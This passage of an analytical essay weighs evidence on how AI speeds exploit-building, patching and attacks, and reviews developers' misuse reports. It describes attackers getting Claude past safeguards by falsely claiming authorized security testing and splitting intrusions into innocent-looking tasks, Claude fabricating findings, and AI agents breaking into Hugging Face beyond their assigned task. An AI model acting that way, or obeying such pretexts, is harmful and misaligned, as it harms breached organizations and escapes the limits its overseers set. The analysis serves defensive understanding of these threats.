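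This comparison used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do it. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. They also gave it 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

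The model failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set. The Firefox test also left out the rest of the browser, and a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The assumption that attackers can build an exploit in under a day is therefore realistic for some flaws but too pessimistic for others.

Suppose a researcher privately reports a serious flaw on day 0. Anthropic says that maintainers take an average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the patch comes out on day 14. An attacker studies it and has an exploit on day 15. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, gives 43 days as the median time to resolve flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a typical user takes that long to install the patch after its release, they install it on day 57, and the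 exposure window is 42 days. If another attacker already had an exploit on day 0, the window for that attacker is 57 days.

| Change to the example | Window if the attacker learns of the flaw from the patch | Window if the attacker had an exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42 days | 57 days |
| The maintainer writes the patch in 1 day, not 14 | 42 days | 44 days |
| The attacker needs 14 days to build the exploit, not 1 | 29 days | 57 days |
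| Users install the patch in 7 days, not 43 | 6 days | 21 days |

Faster installation shortens the window most in both cases. Writing the patch sooner doesn't help against an attacker who learns of the flaw from the patch, because the exploit and the installation both come 13 days earlier. But it does give other attackers less time to find the flaw on their own.

Some organizations can already install patches in about a week. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. But an intruder may need only one unpatched machine, and at a company with 1,000 enrolled machines, about 100 would not have been offered the patch after a week.

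Open-source software can have a further delay, because the fix often appears in the public source code before users can install it. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days. Adding that gap to the example would lengthen the window from 42 to 61 days. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

Projects sometimes fix a flaw in their main code but not in a released version that people use. Users of that version stay exposed even if they install every update. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's research on these "backport gaps".

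### What happened to the flaws Anthropic reported

Project Glasswing provides the best public record of how quickly maintainers fix flaws found by AI. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Maintainers were already asking it to slow down, so reporting these faster might have achieved little.

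The two-week average used in the example may be too low. If Anthropic calculated it only from flaws that maintainers had patched, it leaves out the 455 that were still unpatched.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period, so it expected many more patches soon. It was probably also undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. And its reports were adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

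Only some of the expected patches arrived. The totals below include flaws of every severity because Anthropic's later summary doesn't give a figure directly comparable with the 530. They come from Anthropic's dashboard as it stood in May and the company's November 2 update.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
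| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Maintainers released more than 500 further patches, so Anthropic was right that many were on the way. But the 90-day period for all 1,596 reports in the May total had ended by August 20. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 of them would still have had no patch in November. Some were duplicates or false alarms, so the number of real flaws without a patch is smaller. The 12% rate also includes recent reports that maintainers had little time to handle.

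Unannounced patches can explain some of the remaining gap, though the November count includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck reported a much lower count, 217 fixes, with only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen found that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 is the number with a released patch. VulnCheck says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the increase of 15 may partly reflect delays in Anthropic's record-keeping.

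The evidence that maintainers are overloaded is stronger. By November, they had not responded to 1,452 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic had also made their work harder by reporting some flaws more than once. It says it lowered several totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

The curl project has already changed how it handles reports because of the "avalanche" it receives. Since October 26, according to Cornelißen, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This saves the maintainers time but lets attackers read about a flaw before there is a fix. That may be a reasonable trade for minor flaws, provided the person reporting it has judged the severity correctly.

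Cornelißen also runs a small AI bug-finding project, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. Each open-source project received eight reports on average, close to Anthropic's average of about 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in results. Cornelißen credits the checking done before each report is sent and the reproducible proof included with it. Cornelißen has an interest in promoting the project, and the maintainers who received its reports may have had more time. Still, most of Anthropic's reports were sent without an outside check, which left maintainers to sort real flaws from false alarms.

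Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and notes that users may not have widely installed it. The dashboard has no installation figures, so it can't show how many of the 629 patched flaws still leave users exposed, or how many people the program has protected.

### When the owner controls the code

Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla's April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, this was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

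Mozilla has unusual control over the whole process. It has paid engineers, decides when to release new versions, and can send updates automatically, so most users only need to restart the browser. The result shows that a capable organization can handle many reports at once. It is weaker evidence about organizations that have to wait for someone else's patch or test every update before installing it.

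Companies also patched flaws quickly with Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, even though Anthropic had searched their code with a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

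The two totals aren't enough to show how large this difference is, because Anthropic didn't say how many flaws Claude Security had found, how serious they were, or how many companies took part. Customers would have fixed 70% of the flaws if they had found 3,000, but only 7% if they had found 30,000.

Large software companies are also releasing more patches. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time".

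Anthropic took these examples as signs that patched software was reaching users much more quickly, but the examples mostly show how many patches the companies produced. Those companies' customers now have more to test and install. If a hospital's IT staff can test 20 patches a month and 100 arrive, 80 will be waiting at the end of the month unless the staff speed up or skip some tests. A larger release can therefore leave some flaws open to attack for longer, even as it makes the software safer for customers who keep up.

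Choosing which patches to install first would reduce this problem. Resilient Cyber cites research by the security company Endor Labs, which found that 92% of the critical open-source flaws that traditional scanners flagged were not reachable in the application using the code. A team that could reliably identify the other 8% would have far fewer patches to install urgently.

But some of the ratings teams use for this purpose assume a human attacker. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and gained full control through at least one. Triggering a flaw is only part of an attack, so the ratings may still be useful. However, a low rating is no longer a safe reason to delay a patch for months.

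### Volunteers, old software and industrial equipment

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who work in their spare time. They have to find the cause of a flaw, design a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it on different systems and coordinate its publication. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, noted in *Project Glasswing* that most have no security budget. Resilient Cyber argued that volunteers and companies differ in resources and incentives, and that better bug-finding doesn't change this.

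A volunteer also has little control over what happens after the patch comes out. Companies may have copied the code into their own products, and each must then release an update to its customers. This can take months, even if an AI model writes the original patch in a minute.

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the work. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort and fix reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic's later $35 million fund supports patching, automated repair and designs that prevent whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). But the fund consists of credits for using AI models, which do not pay for maintainers' time. The credits will help most if models can do work that maintainers would otherwise do themselves.

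Businesses that sell products built on open-source code can also fix its flaws. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, fixed 400 flaws through a project called Lightwell, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). This approach depends on customers who will pay for the software, so it is less likely to help an obscure project that many other programs use.

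Legacy software may have no maintainer. Its flaws then remain exploitable until the owner replaces the program or isolates it from attackers. An AI system could write a patch for an abandoned program, but someone would still have to test it, distribute it and take responsibility if it failed.

Owners of industrial equipment may be unable to install a patch until long after it exists. Power grids, water systems and factories often can't stop for an update. Xiao and colleagues noted that such equipment may have fixed maintenance periods, guarantees of continuous operation and firmware that only the manufacturer can change. The Cloud Security Alliance says operators may update medical devices only every few quarters or years, partly because of certification requirements.

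If a water plant can install patches only when it stops for maintenance every six months, and patches appear at random times, each patch waits three months on average and some wait nearly six. If a patch were produced in one day instead of 14, the plant would usually still install it at the same shutdown. In about one case in 14, a shutdown would fall within those 13 days, and the plant would install the patch six months sooner.

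While they wait, operators can protect such equipment by separating it from the rest of the network, limiting who may log in and keeping records that reveal an intrusion. These measures also give some protection against flaws that nobody has found. For a plant that can't patch quickly, AI that helps set up and monitor these defenses may be more useful than AI that finds more flaws.

### Automated patching

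AI companies hope to reduce the backlog by having agents write the patches as well. In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a fix, and runs tests to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. Google said that open-source projects had added 72 of its security fixes to their code over the previous six months, and that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

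Each accepted fix is evidence that CodeMender can produce patches good enough for real projects. But 72 fixes in six months is about 12 a month, and the figure doesn't show how many patches the researchers rejected or how long their reviews took. It is also more than a year old, so CodeMender may now be much more productive. Still, Joyce's claim that such agents effectively eliminate the human bottleneck could be true only if human review were much lighter than Google described in 2025.

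Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches listed for OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. But outside experts had tested those patches first, so the rate doesn't show how good the models' unreviewed work is.

Anthropic also keeps people in the process. According to TNW, Claude Security writes a small code change and a test to confirm that the flaw stays fixed, but a person must approve every patch before it takes effect. A wrong patch can leave the flaw open, add a new one or stop a program that a hospital needs. A reviewer who understands the program can catch some of these mistakes, but on a small project the only such person may be the overworked maintainer.

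Using AI to write patches would help clear the backlog of known flaws. By itself, it would do less to shorten the exposure window, because in the illustration users took three times as long to install the patch as the maintainer took to write it. AI could also speed up installation by testing updates against each customer's systems and finding the machines that still need them. The companies have published much less evidence about this use of AI than about finding flaws or writing patches.

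Google and Anthropic are also trying to reduce the number of patches that users need. Google has used CodeMender to rewrite existing code so that certain memory errors can no longer occur. Xiao and colleagues recommended moving critical components to memory-safe languages, which is slow for a large program.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Google's security firm Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of a week before the patch was released.

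The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches come out and a tenth 115 days before. The average is minus seven days, but users could have prevented the attacks on the first nine flaws by patching within five days. Stopping the first attacks on the tenth would have required earlier discovery or some other defense.

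Security companies that measure from the date a flaw is published also find that attackers move quickly. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers went after 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

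Organizations typically take several weeks longer to install a patch than attackers take to start using the flaw. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they detected that were on a US government list of flaws already under attack, and that repair times were rising (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Moody's, the credit-rating company, put the median time to patch known exploited flaws at 87 days, compared with 43 days in Verizon's data (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

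These comparisons cover only flaws that attackers chose to exploit. Google counted 141 such flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while the monthly number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story for The Record. As far as anyone knows, attackers therefore exploited well under 1% of newly disclosed flaws. Defenders don't have to patch every flaw within a day, but they need a way to tell which ones attackers will choose.

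The 141 exploited flaws already exceeded the 127 that Google counted in all of 2025. At the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google attributed the increase to faster exploitation of high-risk flaws, not a surge in new zero-days. This fits Microsoft's warning that patches reveal flaws to attackers, and suggests installing patches faster could prevent many of the attacks.

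It is unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. But Kelli Vanderlee, one of its authors, said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for studying patches than for finding zero-days. The number of exploited flaws could also have risen because people disclosed more flaws or security companies got better at noticing attacks.

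Most of the earlier fall in the time to exploitation probably had causes other than AI. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and traced most successful intrusions to basic human and system failures. Townsend (2026) reported in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, because an attacker can use AI to build an exploit without leaving signs of it on the victim's network.

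Many intrusions would also still happen with faster patching. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits were the most common way into a network but accounted for only 32% of intrusions. Another 11% came from voice phishing, which software patches can't stop because it relies on deceiving people by phone.

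## Reports of criminals and states misusing AI models

A victim's network often doesn't show whether an intruder used AI, so much of the direct evidence comes from the companies whose models attackers use. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft publish reports of this misuse, separate from their accounts of intrusions by their own AI agents. The misuse reports show that criminals and government hackers now use AI at every stage of an intrusion. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is or how much it helps attackers, and people have used similar cases to support very different conclusions.

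### How a company makes a misuse report

Anthropic uses automated safeguards and a team of investigators to find users who seem to be planning or carrying out attacks. Some investigations start with a tip or someone else's public report. The company bans these users' accounts, adjusts its detection systems, and shares information with authorities, other companies and sometimes the victims. It later publishes some of the cases.

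A developer's records can reveal things a victim would never see, such as an attacker's preparations and mistakes. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an Iranian state group asked the Gemini model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the campaign.

Google also found Russian government hackers using malware that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Google's analysts learned this by studying the malware, since Gemini's records would not have shown requests to Qwen.

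A misuse report can show that someone used a particular model for a particular purpose, but not how many others do the same. AI companies are more likely to miss careful attackers, so the most skilled ones may be absent from their reports. Companies also have little reason to publish routine cases, so the attackers they describe may be more impressive than most of those they caught. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

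The records also can't show whether an attack would have succeeded without AI. If a criminal asks a model for a script that guesses passwords, the company can see that the model wrote it, but not whether the criminal would otherwise have downloaded a similar script for free.

### The extortion scheme of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

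Claude helped the criminal break into networks and choose which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given it standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorized security testing. Anthropic called this kind of attack "vibe hacking", in which a person sets a general goal and leaves most of the details to the AI.

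Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. The range of work Claude did supports this, but Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid a ransom. The instructions and ransom notes in the report are simulated, so outsiders can't examine the originals.

The same report said that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have required years of training. This counts against Google's 2024 premise that attackers already had skills. Even a few such cases show that AI can turn unskilled people into attackers, but they don't show how many.

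### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

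The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. The framework relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools.

Anthropic said AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work without human help. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic based the percentage on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which at times came several per second, but didn't publish the calculation.

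The percentage measures how much of the work AI did, not how well the attack would have gone without people. It also seems to exclude building the framework. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system and said people had done it. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. If so, AI saved the attackers a lot of work but did not remove the need for experts.

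Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is unclear how long this obstacle will last, since later models are better at checking their own work.

#### Criticism of the evidence

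Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses an intruder used, that other organizations can search their own records for. Investigators usually include them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing defenses could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described.

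Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under private agreements but did not want to release them publicly, CyberScoop reported. This partly answers the complaint about usefulness, at least for organizations with such agreements, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the account. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which included indicators for a group Volexity believed was using AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report included internet addresses and domain names for several groups.

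Indicators would help confirm that an attack happened, but they wouldn't show how much AI contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in, and what ordinary tools could have done. Answering these questions would require samples of the attackers' requests and of Claude's failures. Klein described some of the human involvement to CyberScoop, but only in general terms.

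Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. Anthropic does benefit if people think open models are dangerous, and Meta had an interest too because it released such models, but neither company's interest shows whether the report is accurate.

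Some of the confusion came from news coverage. CyberScoop began its article by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets and only a few breaches. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attacks, closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it had access to private ones. She suggested that the group wanted people to notice. Whether or not she is right, a group that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to use a model its developer can't monitor, and such a group would be the least likely to appear in reports from Anthropic or Google.

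### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample reduces reliance on a few striking cases. The paper summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the list's broad categories, from reconnaissance to final damage.

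Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Their main finding was that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Most attackers used AI to prepare attacks. About two-thirds used it to develop malware, while 54 of the 832 attackers (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. From the first half of the year to the second, activity shifted somewhat toward work inside networks. For example, looking for user accounts became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

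Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. They inferred that the attackers who gained most from AI weren't necessarily the most skilled. This is some of the better evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers with serious work, although it relies on Anthropic's own ratings of both skill and risk.

#### How much the rise in risk shows

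The average risk score can rise without any increase in successful attacks, because an attacker can score above zero before harming anyone. Many traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so an attacker who hasn't affected anyone scores zero. Guru and colleagues added their components instead, because they wanted to flag someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. This is sensible for a company trying to stop attacks early.

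Better detection could also have changed the mix of accounts, as Guru and colleagues acknowledged. The sample had about 0.5 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the year, and nearly 1.3 in the second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would need to have become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. Such a large improvement is possible. Anthropic expanded its detection of cyberattacks after discovering the espionage campaign, around the start of the second half.

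The choice of accounts could have had a similar effect. The 832 were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to identify the techniques. Attackers who do more with a model leave more detail, so the sample probably contains too many of them. This alone wouldn't produce a rise, but it would if the company's records became more detailed during the year.

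Guru and colleagues also wrote that the number of attackers using AI was growing. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% doesn't show this, because the share of risky accounts can increase while the total number of accounts falls. It is reasonable evidence that the attackers Anthropic catches are using Claude for more serious work, and weaker evidence about attackers in general.

### Anthropic's cases in 2026

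In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the methods of the Chinese espionage campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. Groups either built their own frameworks for running AI agents or downloaded public ones. The number of break-ins Anthropic could confirm varied widely from case to case.

| Attacker and year of report | Organizations targeted | Access that Anthropic reported |
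|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 possibly affected | Data from several |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | More than 20 | Email from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, 2026 | About 50 | At least three |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 |

These figures show that a report of 50 targets may involve far fewer victims. They aren't success rates, because one group's targets may include every network it scanned, while another's may include only those it seriously tried to enter.

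The Russian-speaking group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, change it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally made attackers' work harder by learning to recognize their tools, which forces them to build new ones. Anthropic thought capable attackers could now respond faster than defenders, "at least in theory". This threatens one advantage that Google and Microsoft claimed for large security companies, namely that each attack they see improves their defenses. Products that look for suspicious behavior should be less affected than those that look for particular files.

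The Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. If even some of the flaws are real, attackers are gaining new zero-days while defenders use AI to remove old ones, which complicates Google's argument about zero-days.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, used AI to work faster. One of them collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that reviewed its alerts the next morning would be too late.

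Anthropic nonetheless described the attacks themselves as familiar. They relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and none used an entirely new kind of technique. AI had lowered their cost by doing work that used to require a team. Anthropic also warned against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because people had directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

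Since the attackers used Anthropic's weaker models, these cases support OpenAI's point about mid-tier models. They also show that a developer can't prevent such attacks by withholding only its best model.

### Google's reports

Google has an advantage over Anthropic as a source because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google's threat analysts combine those investigations with Gemini's records and their own research, so they can find attackers who use other companies' models and can sometimes see what happened to the victim.

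The reports' wording has become much more alarming in less than two years. In January 2025, Google found that attackers were using Gemini to be more productive, not to gain new capabilities. That November, it reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy malware that used AI while it ran. Google listed five examples of malware with AI features. Two were experimental, and one of those could not yet compromise a victim's device. Of the three in real use, one contained text meant to fool AI security tools but did not use a model itself. The evidence showed a new kind of experiment more than a large change in attacks.

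The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* again focused mainly on attackers' productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. The May 2026 edition reported a move toward "industrial-scale application" of AI. It also said that attackers most commonly used AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting.

The May report also detailed the zero-day exploit that Joyce later mentioned to Congress. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a web-based administration tool, where it let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its reasons included the script's textbook style, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the AI had apparently invented. These are stronger evidence that AI wrote the script than that it found the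 flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini. It told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

By September, attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", according to a Google report quoted by Gizmodo. In one of the report's cases, described by CyberInsider, a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy".

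Google went further on November 16, when it said in the title of its new *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that activity by AI agents "Crosses a Significant Threshold". In a companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted its AI Threat Defense product. Selling that product gives Google a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, though the product may well help.

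### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports

OpenAI's findings in October 2025 were more reassuring than Google's a month later. According to The Stack, OpenAI reported that attackers had used its models to write basic prototypes for controlling infected machines, "consistent with low-to-mid maturity malware". By April 2026, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was warning that attackers used AI to improve phishing, speed up malware development, avoid detection and operate on a larger scale. Help Net Security quoted the warning in *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, an article on OpenAI's plan to give defenders more access. The warning described attackers' behavior in general rather than new cases, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly their use of AI had changed.

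Microsoft can often see an attack from the victim's side because many victims use its operating system and email service. In July 2026 it reported on a method of spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later cited that report when it described the Russian-speaking group using the same method. The two accounts together are stronger evidence than either alone because the companies have different kinds of records. Microsoft's could show how the malware was delivered, while Anthropic's could show how the group had used Claude to prepare and run its operations.

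Microsoft's wording changed less than Google's between 2025 and October 2026, when its staff summary still described AI-run attacks as few.

This conflicts less with the other reports than it appears to. Anthropic reports the most notable cases of people misusing Claude, so AI plays a large part in nearly every case. Microsoft looks at attacks of all kinds, most of which may involve little AI. Hultquist's remark is consistent with both, because an attacker who asks a chatbot to translate an email is using AI "in some capacity" without having it carry out the attack.

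### Four conclusions from similar facts

In October 2025, Anthropic treated the extortion scheme as one sign of an inflection point. The published cases show that attacks as a whole have changed only if they represent a wider trend and are not just the best examples Anthropic could find. The spread of similar methods among unconnected groups in 2026 and Google's findings from victims' networks make this more plausible than it was in 2025.

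The same cases are evidence that safeguards work only if companies catch most attackers before they do serious harm, and if bans stop them. Anthropic did detect and ban the attackers, and one criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model never did. But Anthropic found the extortionist and the Chinese spies only after they had broken into several organizations. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the owner's expense. Banning a stolen key cuts off its legitimate owner, and the attacker can switch to another key.

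Beaumont and other skeptics concluded from the familiar techniques and Claude's fabricated results that AI gives attackers little they didn't already have. But attackers may not need new techniques to do more damage if AI makes attacks cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that trying to extort a small firm takes $2,000 of labor and has a 5% chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected income is only $1,000, so a criminal seeking profit leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the labor to $200, the attempt becomes worthwhile, even with the same techniques and chance of success. Anthropic made this argument in general terms, and it is a good reason not to judge the danger by whether the techniques are new. The skeptics were right, however, that the 2025 reports contained little evidence about costs.

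OpenAI cited attackers' growing use of AI as a reason to equip defenders. Anthropic argued in its espionage report that the abilities the attackers had exploited were also crucial for defense, and its investigators had used Claude to analyze the case. Joyce, in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, presented attackers as trying to match gains that defenders had already made. These cases justify wider access only if the extra tools would help the likely victims more than they would help attackers who obtained them. That is a reasonable assumption for a bank with a security team, but less so for the small organizations in the extortion case. Bug-finding tools would also do little against the many intrusions that began with a stolen password.

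### What better data would look like

Researchers could test whether the published cases represent a wider change by investigating intrusions from the victims' side. They would need to compare a random sample of recent intrusions, not just those already linked to AI, with similar ones from earlier years. They could measure how long each stage took, how many victims each group attacked at once, and how much the victims lost. If the published cases are typical, groups of the same size should now be attacking more organizations, or doing so faster.

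Identifying AI use would still be difficult. Volexity inferred that a group was using AI from its nonsensical decisions, rapid pace and unusually varied campaigns, but acknowledged that no single sign was conclusive. Matching victims' records with a developer's would be more reliable, as the hotel Wi-Fi case suggests. A victim's records show what the intruder achieved, and the developer's show which steps the model carried out.

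To test whether safeguards work, companies would need to track attackers after banning them. A ban probably achieved something if the group's attacks then stopped or slowed for months, but not if they continued at the same pace with another model. No single AI company can see this, but several could if they shared threat indicators with each other and with firms that investigate breaches.

Pooled reporting could also show roughly how many attackers the companies miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic catches 100 of the groups that misuse both Claude and ChatGPT, OpenAI catches 80, and 20 groups appear on both lists. Anthropic has caught a quarter of the groups on OpenAI's list. If it has also caught a quarter of all such groups, there are about 400, and the two companies together have missed about 240. The true number would be higher if both companies tend to catch the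 same careless attackers. The estimate would exclude groups that use only open-weight models, so investigators would have to look for them on victims' networks.

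## The companies' own incidents and discoveries, and their joint warnings

Besides cases of misuse, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions in 2026 that no person had ordered. Their staff or testing partners had given AI agents a hacking exercise or a research task, and the agents searched other organizations' computers for answers.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

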